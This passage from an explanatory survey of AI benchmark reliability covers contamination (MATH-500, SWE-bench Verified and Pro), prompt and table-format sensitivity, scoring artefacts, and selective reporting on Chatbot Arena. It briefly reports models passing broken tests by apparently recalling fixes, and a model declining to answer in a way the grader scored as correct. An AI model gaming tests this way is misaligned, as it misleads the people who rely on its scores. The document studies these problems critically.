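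Shao and colleagues argue that training with spurious rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's scores by making it write Python code more often. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, without running it, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Afterward, the share with code rose above 90%. This can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for those without, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and even a rise to 100% would have added 11.5, roughly half of the gain.

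Wu and colleagues agree that clipping strengthens a model's existing behavior, but they think that behavior was recall of MATH-500. They also attribute much of the gain to format. The standard chat template, the fixed layout that marks whose turn it is, considerably lowers the Qwen model's score before training, and much of the improvement from training only recovered that loss.

To test their explanation, they built RandomCalculation, which generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps that no model can have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 and 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorization produced the gain on MATH-500, because the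 two tests differ in more than whether the model had seen the questions. For example, a latent habit such as writing code may help less on long calculations with decimal answers.

Two later studies found signs of something besides contamination. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clipping effect is too weak to act as a learning signal, and report gains from random rewards in Llama models as well as in Qwen-Math and QwQ. They too relied mainly on MATH-500, so their result would be more convincing on a newer test, though Llama 3.1 8B could complete few MATH-500 problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave coin-flip rewards to an OLMo 2 model whose training input consisted of random word fragments. The outcome depended sharply on whether the fragments came with a general instruction to solve a maths problem. The input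 contained no actual problem to remember, so the instruction seems to trigger useful behaviour that random updates can then strengthen.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It is well established that Qwen2.5's training data contained MATH-500 questions, but how much of the 21.4-point gain this explains is unknown. Either way, the result undermines other reported advances. One-shot RL, which trains a model on a single problem, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, less than 5 points more than the coin flip did. Shao and colleagues found that one-shot RL often produced no gain on models from other families.

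### Probes for tables

The simplest check on a table benchmark is to ask the questions without the tables. A model that still answers well above chance must be using its memory or clues in the question. *GLEAN*, Wang's study of scoring rules on Squall, also measured how much surface clues help on TabFact, where statements are true or false. Wang trained a simple classifier only on surface features, such as how many words and numbers a statement shares with its table, the table's size, and words like "not", "most" and "highest". After 10,000 training examples, it was right on 51.7% of 10,000 test statements, compared with 50.3% for always choosing the more common label. Such cues therefore cannot explain a high TabFact score, but the experiment did not test whether large language models remember the statements.

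*Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives indirect evidence about memorisation. Its benchmark, TabIS, asks models to choose the correct one of two statements about a table. The correct statement comes from an existing public dataset, based partly on Wikipedia, and the researchers produced the false one, mostly with language models. A model that had memorised the public dataset could recognise the correct statement without understanding the table. Even with the table, however, most of the open models scored only 50 to 60%, when guessing would give 50%, so memorisation cannot have helped them much. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 86%, but that score alone doesn't show whether it used the tables or recognised the statements.

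Wang also altered 1,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions. Reordering the columns had a small effect on TAPEX and TAPAS, the two older table models, and rewording the questions had almost none. Swapping a value mentioned in the question for another from the same column cut TAPEX's F1 score from 0.51 to 0.35 and TAPAS's from 0.29 to 0.21. These drops may not reflect memorisation, because human reviewers found that such swaps usually change the correct answer. If a question asks how many nations competed in Beijing and the swap turns Beijing into Athens, 204 is no longer right. The scoring rule still counts 204 as correct, so even a model that reads the table perfectly would lose points. Wang therefore treats the swaps as stress tests.

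Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, offer a more careful design. They make aligned versions of a dataset, each of which destroys a different kind of information. Applied to the Olympics table, the versions would look like this:

| Version | The Beijing row | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2008, Beijing, China, 204 | Everything |
| Like | 2004, London, USA, 24 | Typical values for each column, in random combinations |
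| Swapped | 1900, London, Greece, 12 | The pattern of values, after consistent replacement |
| Obfuscated | 2008, code 2, code 5, 204 | Rows and numbers, without column names or words |

The model then takes two kinds of five-option multiple-choice test, in which it either fills in a missing cell or picks the one genuine row. If it does well on the real version and badly on the "like" version, it probably knows which values belong together. Silvestri and colleagues use McNemar's paired test to compare the model with random guessing and with guesses based on how common each value is.

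A study of seven models and eight well-known datasets found clear evidence of contamination in four of the datasets. Older tests that require exact recall had missed some of it. None of the six models tested on Adult, a widely used set of census records, could complete any of 250 rows, whereas one Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows from the small Iris flower dataset.

The threshold for contamination is low, however. A model counts as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real version, and general knowledge can be enough for that. Anyone who knows that Beijing is in China can fill in the Olympics row without having seen the table. The datasets are also used mainly to predict one column from the others, such as whether a *Titanic* passenger survived. The probes test for familiarity with the data but don't measure how many points it adds to a score on that task.

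### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented official finding of benchmark contamination concerns SWE-bench, a programming benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then reported scores on it with most major releases. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores, urged other developers to stop too, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

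Part of the problem was the scoring. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name that was not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the report. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record stood at 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

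But models passed problems that should have been almost impossible, which led OpenAI to suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without having seen the benchmark.

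To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each coding task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that the questions did not give away too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a bug report and the exact code change when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from memory when given a fragment of the task description. OpenAI concluded that every leading model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

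The evidence that models were exposed to the test problems is strong, but the evidence that exposure raised their scores is weaker. OpenAI states that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added. Some of the 31 unlikely successes may have been good guesses. Still, the suspect passes account for up to six points and the room left for legitimate improvement is under three, so a small gain on the benchmark means very little. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

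OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date as July 8, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

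This second verdict concerned faulty tasks, but the scores again raise the possibility of contamination. In eight months the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some of these had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Others tested for requirements that the prompt did not state, which a model could meet by inferring them from the surrounding code, by guessing, or by having seen the original fix.

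## How prompts and table formats change the score

Even with a clean test and a correct answer key, a model's score depends on how the questions are worded and how the tables are formatted. Most benchmarks fix one wording and one table format. If an equally sensible alternative would put a different model first, the ranking partly reflects an arbitrary choice.

### One table in several formats

Here are three rows of the Olympics table as CSV:

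```
Year,City,Nations
2012,London,204
2008,Beijing,204
2004,Athens,201
```

as Markdown:

```
|Year|City|Nations|
|---|---|---|
|2012|London|204|
|2008|Beijing|204|
|2004|Athens|201|
```

as JSON:

```
{"0": {"Year": "2012", "City": "London", "Nations": "204"},
 "1": {"Year": "2008", "City": "Beijing", "Nations": "204"},
 "2": {"Year": "2004", "City": "Athens", "Nations": "201"}}
```

and as CSV again, with the rows shuffled:

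```
Year,City,Nations
2004,Athens,201
2012,London,204
2008,Beijing,204
```

All four versions of the table show 2008 and 2012 as the years with the most participating countries, but the model receives a quite different string for each version. In CSV, 204 is connected to "Nations" only by being the third value in its line, whereas JSON repeats the column name next to every value. Shuffling the rows changes the answer to questions such as "Which city comes last in the table?", so test makers have to leave them out.

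### Stability of answers, averages and rankings

"Prompt sensitivity" can refer to changes in a single answer, in a model's average score or in the ranking of several models. Suppose a model solves items 1 to 80 of a 100-item test when the tables are in CSV, and items 11 to 90 when they are in JSON. It scores 80% both times, but its result changes on 20 items. Those changes cancel out in the average, but they matter to an analyst with one question about one table. The ranking is most likely to change when the models' scores are close, which is also true of errors in an answer key.

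Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. If m prompts each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m² × (n³ − n) )

where R̄ is the average of the sums. Suppose three prompts rank model A first, first and second, model B second, third and first, and model C third, second and third. The sums are 4, 6 and 8, their squared distances from 6 add up to 8, and W is 12 × 8 / (9 × 24) = 0.44. Three identical rankings would give a W of 1. Random rankings give 1/m on average, so a W of 0.3 is no better than chance for three prompts but well above chance for thirty.

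### ToRR

ToRR, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, measures all three kinds of stability. Its 35 prompt configurations pair each serialization with five versions of the table: the original, one with shuffled rows, one with shuffled columns, one with rows and columns swapped, and one with empty rows added. It uses 100 items from each dataset (79 from one of them). All 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind today's best.

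If s(i, c) is a model's score between 0 and 1 on item i in configuration c, the two main measures are

performance = average of s(i, c) over all configurations, items and datasets

robustness = 1 − average over items and datasets of [ highest s(i, c) − lowest s(i, c) ]

An item that a model solves in 34 of the 35 configurations adds 0.97 to the performance average but counts as 0 for robustness.

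Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 shared the best performance score, 0.50. Six of the datasets use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text and can give even good answers low scores, so 0.50 does not mean that the models got half the answers right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.92 on WikiTableQuestions and 0.15 on SciGen, which asks for descriptions of scientific tables.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the best robustness score, 0.70, which means its best and worst results on the same item were 0.30 apart on average. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call the models' behaviour strikingly brittle. However, the score is very strict because it compares the best and worst of 35 attempts. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing in each configuration, it would fail at least once on 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 51% of the items it normally solves.

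Average scores varied far less between serializations than scores on single items did. No serialization was consistently best across models and datasets. For a given model and dataset, the averages for the best and worst serializations typically differed by about five points, though the gap reached 23 points for Llama 3.1 405B on a fact-checking set. On WikiTableQuestions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average varied by only two points, while its scores on single items varied by 20 points on average.

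Small changes in score can reorder models that perform similarly. Eight of the 14 models scored between 88% and 92% on WikiTableQuestions, and changing how the tables were serialized moved each of their scores by two to five points. No format is best for every model, so benchmark makers cannot solve the problem by finding the right one.

Averaging over several configurations makes rankings more consistent. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, agreement between rankings (W) rose from 0.35 when each used one configuration to 0.93 when each used 11. On NumericNLG, another set of scientific tables, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.54. Across the benchmark, 50 items in two configurations gave about as reliable a ranking as 100 items in one. Extra prompts are therefore useful when new gold answers are expensive, because they reuse the existing ones.

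The starting value for FinQA is surprisingly low. Models averaged between 4% and 47% on it, and changing the serialization moved each model's score by only two to six points, so the weakest models should have stayed at the bottom under almost any prompt. The finding that using several prompts improves a ranking is safer to rely on than the exact size of the improvement.

Format also mattered only moderately in a newer study of table retrieval, the task of finding the table needed to answer a question. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026), one retrieval model did badly with all six formats tested, ranking the right table first for 18.6% to 25.7% of questions, depending on the format.

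### Shuffled rows, renamed columns and cells full of text

Larger changes to a table can expose shortcuts that a model learned from one benchmark. For *RobuT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had annotators alter the tables and questions of WikiTableQuestions and two similar datasets in ten ways, without changing the answers. The table shows how many points four models lost on WikiTableQuestions. The researchers had trained TAPAS, TAPEX and TableFormer, which are all built for tables, on this dataset.

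| Change | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled | 7.4 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| Columns shuffled | 3.2 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Column names replaced by synonyms | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Column names abbreviated | 8.3 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| One column split into several | 8.4 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Related columns added | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Key words in the question replaced | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
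| Several changes at once | 12.5 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

TAPEX's lead over TableFormer depended on the order of the table rows, even though that order doesn't determine the answers. TAPEX scored 56.9% to TableFormer's 51.0% on the original tables, but only 45.7% to TableFormer's 50.9% when the rows were shuffled. TableFormer's design makes it less dependent on row and column order. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the answers to WikiTableQuestions items often lie in the first three or last two rows, so a model trained on them can learn to favour those positions.

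GPT-3, prompted with only two solved examples, lost less than TAPAS and TAPEX on most of the changes. But it started from a lower score, and the researchers tested it on only 200 items per change, so a one-point drop is a difference of two questions. An ordinary paraphrase would lower scores less than the rewordings did, because annotators had to look for wordings that changed the answer of another table model, TaBERT.

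Wang later reran the tests in *GLEAN* with similar results. Combining several changes lowered exact match from 47.1% to 34.3% for TAPEX and from 25.9% to 18.2% for the smaller version of TAPAS. Wang also tested a small Qwen2.5 model on 885 questions from another benchmark, using six serializations. Its F1 stayed between 3.7% and 4.2%, but only because the model failed in every format.

In *Same Content, Different Representations*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) changed the structure of tables while keeping their content. To build their benchmark, RePairTQA, they took tables from BIRD and two other datasets and moved several columns into sentences. In the Olympics table, for example, a text column with entries like "Beijing hosted 204 nations" might replace the columns for the city and the number of nations. They compared language models that read the table directly,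 systems that write SQL queries, and hybrids that do both.

| System | Type | Original tables | Tables with sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan | SQL | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| LLM-NL2SQL | SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Weaver | Hybrid | 62.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| H-STAR | Hybrid | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct | 38.2% | 36.7% |

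XiYan fell from first place to last. A SQL query can sort suppliers by account balance when the balances have their own column, but not when each balance is inside a sentence. The drop therefore reflects a predictable limit of SQL rather than an arbitrary effect of the prompt, and the claim that XiYan is "best at answering questions about tables" holds only for tables that give such values their own columns. The models that read the tables directly lost only one to three points on average. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored lower in all seven parts of the benchmark, by between 1.3 and 7.7 points.

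Real tables also have gaps and repeated rows. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) added both to the tables of an existing benchmark and tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duplicate rows cut Llama's accuracy on sums from 41% to 20%, while Qwen's stayed at about 30%. When asked for averages, both models lost nearly half their accuracy or more. Shuffling the columns lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points across three types of question.

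The results for duplicate rows and missing values are weaker evidence about the effect of prompts than the results for shuffled columns, because duplicating rows or deleting values can change the problem itself. Two identical rows in a sales table may be a clerical error or two real sales, but Wolff and Hulsebos counted an answer as correct only if it treated them as an error. When a value was missing, they calculated the expected sum as if it were zero. Qwen's accuracy at looking up single values rose from 29% to 43% after they deleted relevant cells. They suggest that the model declined to answer when the value was gone, which their grader accepted as correct.

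### Wording and layout in question answering

The best-known evidence of prompt sensitivity comes from questions without tables. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, always with the same solved examples. The median gap between a model's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

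Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least two points in another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so sampling noise cannot explain most of them.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of instructions. They had a language model write paraphrases, removed those that changed the meaning, and kept roughly 200 per task. They then ranked models under different paraphrases and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. Across 25 tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one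 by 46%.

On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues picked this pair of instructions because their rankings agreed least. About 175 instructions form some 15,000 pairs, and each instruction was tested on only 100 items, so chance probably exaggerated the contrast. The low W values are better evidence because they cover all the instructions.

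Norah Alzahrani and colleagues reported in 2024 that minor changes to MMLU, such as reordering the answer options, could move a model by up to eight places in the rankings. Such shifts are a strong reason not to rank the models of 2023 and early 2024 on a single prompt. Newer models appear to be less sensitive to changes in format. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that larger and newer models were more robust to altered tables from Wikipedia, finance and science, although they warn that contamination may affect the results on WikiTableQuestions.

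### Crude answer extraction

Part of the apparent sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, and used rules to extract and match the text of longer answers. The other method used a language model as the judge, as Humanity's Last Exam does.

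Under the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The next table gives the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. For the last column, human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

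| Benchmark | Ranking correlation, conventional scoring | Ranking correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (long stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The results for MATH show that stable rankings do not require a language-model judge. The benchmark's conventional scoring already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were just as stable. This supports Hua and colleagues' main argument that a harness can mistake an unfamiliar phrasing for a wrong answer. The three multiple-choice comparisons are harder to interpret because the judge graded written replies, while the conventional method used only probabilities. Letting the model write its answers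 may itself have made its performance steadier.

Even with better scoring, the models were still inconsistent on some questions. On GPQA Diamond, human graders found that Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half of the questions, though these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. The ranking correlation on that benchmark was still a modest 0.50, but it comes from only four models. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 when they include three stronger models, which were easier to tell apart from the rest.

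The argument weakens the older findings but doesn't overturn them. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks, so some of the instability they found may have come from the scoring. ToRR also uses automatic text matching, though the solved examples in its prompts show models what an answer should look like. RePairTQA used a language-model judge, which agreed with a human in 96 of 100 cases, and scores fell only slightly for the models that read its tables directly.

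The answer format a harness requests can also affect scores. On the largest tables they tested, Wolff and Hulsebos found that Qwen2.5 7B scored about 30 points lower on averages and 60 points lower on subtraction when it had to write its own answer than when it used the original benchmark's multiple-choice format. They found no significant difference between several wordings of the prompt. A leaderboard that fixes the wording but lets developers use different answer formats may therefore control the less important variable.

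### Robustness and mastery of a task

A model may also become less sensitive to prompts simply by getting better at the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, ran nine open-weight models, the newest from 2025, on 100 items from each of six benchmarks. They tested each model on every item in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of solved examples, the randomness of the model's output, and meaningless noise such as tabs in place of spaces. They counted an item as robust only if all 24 answers were the same.

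Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and benchmarks. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models scored 95 to 97% and answered 81 to 94% of the items identically in all 24 versions. Both figures were lower on harder benchmarks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness arises as models master a task, and that researchers may not need to spend as much effort measuring it separately.

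Some of this link between accuracy and consistency is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. The researchers therefore calculated how often all 24 answers to an item would agree if errors occurred at random. At 97% accuracy, they would agree on 0.97²⁴ = 48% of items, far below the observed rates. This gap shows that errors are concentrated on certain items, which one would expect on almost any test. For example, a model that finds 97 of 100 reviews easy and always misreads the other three can be 97% accurate and perfectly consistent without any special resistance to changes in the prompt.

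Accuracy also doesn't fully predict robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%. In the ToRR results for FinQA, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest robustness score, 0.63, because ToRR counts failing in every configuration as stable.

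The findings are reassuring for someone who wants to use a model on a task it has mastered, but they help less with choosing between models on a leaderboard, where small shifts can matter. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe the effect of each prompt change on accuracy as very small. The largest effect was that of noise on RewardBench, a test of judging which of two replies is better, and it accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in the results on single items. Average accuracy was 73%, so the variance due to noise was about 0.005 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.001. The square root is about 0.03, which means the average scores with and without noise typically lay about three points from their overall mean.

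A three-point shift does not affect the ranking if it is the same for every model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Riccardo Lunardi and colleagues in which paraphrasing often lowered scores but left the rankings stable. On RewardBench, however, six of the nine models scored between 74% and 78%, so noise that lowered only some of their scores by three points could easily change their order.

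## Selective reporting and unequal comparisons

Developers choose which results to publish and which competitors' scores to show beside them. Even if every number is accurate, the comparison can mislead if the developer left out weaker runs or gave its own model a better setup than the others.

### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a model, tests each on 500 questions and publishes only the highest score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published variant will on average score about 3.3 points above its true accuracy.

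In practice the effect is smaller, because the variants answer the same questions and only those on which they disagree can separate them. If two variants typically disagree on a share d of the n questions, the best of k equally good variants gains about

advantage = m(k) × √( d / 2n )

where m(k) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. With independent errors, two of these variants would disagree on 160 of the 500 questions, which gives 3.3 points again. If they disagree on only 40, the advantage falls to 1.7 points, which would still be enough to take first place on many leaderboards.

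Unlike adaptive overfitting, this doesn't require feedback during development, since the team could finish all 20 variants before seeing any scores. It also doesn't require bad intent, because releasing the best variant is normal practice.

Real variants also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true ability has a standard deviation of τ across variants and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of s, a share τ² / (τ² + s²) of the lead should persist on new questions. When both are 1.5 points, half of the lead should persist.

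### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection among variants became a public controversy at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes, or battles, into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

On the site's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another is favored ten to one, and a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of their battles.

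In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Providers did not have to publish scores for variants they chose not to release.

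To estimate the benefit of keeping only the best of several variants, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Selecting the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which cannot be right if 20 variants gain 50.

They also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of one of their models scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The first gap is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score. With that much error, a provider that submits two identical copies and keeps the higher score gains about six points on average without improving the model.

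Private variants also give providers data, because a provider that runs its own model sees the prompts visitors send it. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

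Past prompts are useful because some recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure what a provider could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

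| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, but there is little reason to expect training on chats to help with multiple-choice questions on law or chemistry. Chat prompts from a different website would have better tested whether the model had become more helpful in general.

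The researchers' last complaint is about retired models. The site officially listed 47 as retired, but they found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. A retired model's score is based on old prompts, while the mix of prompts keeps changing. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was strong in Russian but retired early, its score would not reflect that strength. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through also changed the ranking of the others.

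### The organisers' reply

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study because they suspected that one of their own models was getting too few battles. The organisers, whose company is now called Arena, have an interest in defending their leaderboard.

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed providers to test such models anonymously. But Arena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this option.

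Part of the dispute is about how models are classified. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9% of the data, separately from open-weight ones. They estimate that the two groups together have 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

They disagree more seriously about how much private testing raises a score. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of a score is about 347 / √votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal variants would gain 2.25 times that, or 14 points.

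The simulated gain of 50 points for 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Noise of 6.3 points would account for only a small part of that spread, so by the formula for real variants, nearly all of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters like the answers. Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds little once votes accumulate, and it argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a provider allowed to try 27 variants is still more likely to find one that suits Arena's voters than a provider that submits one.

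The model that a company enters on the leaderboard may also differ from the one its customers get. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. The organisers said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly released version and tightened their rules. Their first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* disappointed Willison because it stressed that they publish scores only for released models and did not address the hidden scores of unreleased ones.

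The policy Arena published on April 30, 2026 still allows providers to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a provider later releases a model it tested this way, Arena treats the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish all private scores and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the policy includes neither change.

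New votes remove the luck completely only if the old ones no longer count. If 3,000 old votes still count alongside 2,000 new ones, about 60% of an 11-point bonus remains.

### Base models behind table benchmarks

A comparison can be unfair even when the researchers publish every run. Papers that introduce new training data for table tasks usually fine-tune one language model (the base model) on the data and compare the result with earlier table models, which were built on other base models. If the new model scores higher, the reason may be its base model rather than the new data.

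*What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier table models. The developers of only one had compared it with other table models, and the developers of only two had tried several base models. To separate the effects of training data and base model, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the training data of each of four table models (TableLlama, TableLLM, TableBench and Table-GPT). The base models were Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi 3 Small, all with about 7 billion parameters. They tested the 12 resulting models on 16 table benchmarks, eight built from real tables and eight synthetic.

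Changing the base model was enough to produce an apparent gain for TableLLM. The original model, built on CodeLlama, averaged 44.0 on its own benchmarks. With the same training data, the version built on Phi averaged 48.4 and the one built on OLMo averaged 42.5. A paper that presented the Phi version as a new table model could have reported a gain of more than four points without any new method for handling tables.

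Deng and colleagues then averaged each model's scores on benchmarks outside its training data and calculated how much of the variation between the 12 averages came from each source. They used a method called Shapley decomposition, but because every base model appears with every training set, it comes down to a simple ratio:

share due to the base model = variance of the three base-model averages / variance of all 12 averages

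The base model accounted for 81.6% of the variance and the training data for 13.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of the two.

These percentages depend heavily on which base models the researchers chose. Phi was much better than the other two on most of the benchmarks before any training. When the calculation includes only Mistral and OLMo, the base model's share falls to 35.6% and the training data's rises to 53.6%. The 81.6% figure therefore doesn't apply to table models in general, but it does show that comparing table models with different bases is a poor way to tell whose training data are better.

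The next table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on TableLlama's data, which included training questions from HiTab (tables with nested headings) and TabFact.

| Benchmark | In the training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Yes | 35.5 → 70.6 | 27.3 → 67.9 | 39.6 → 63.6 |
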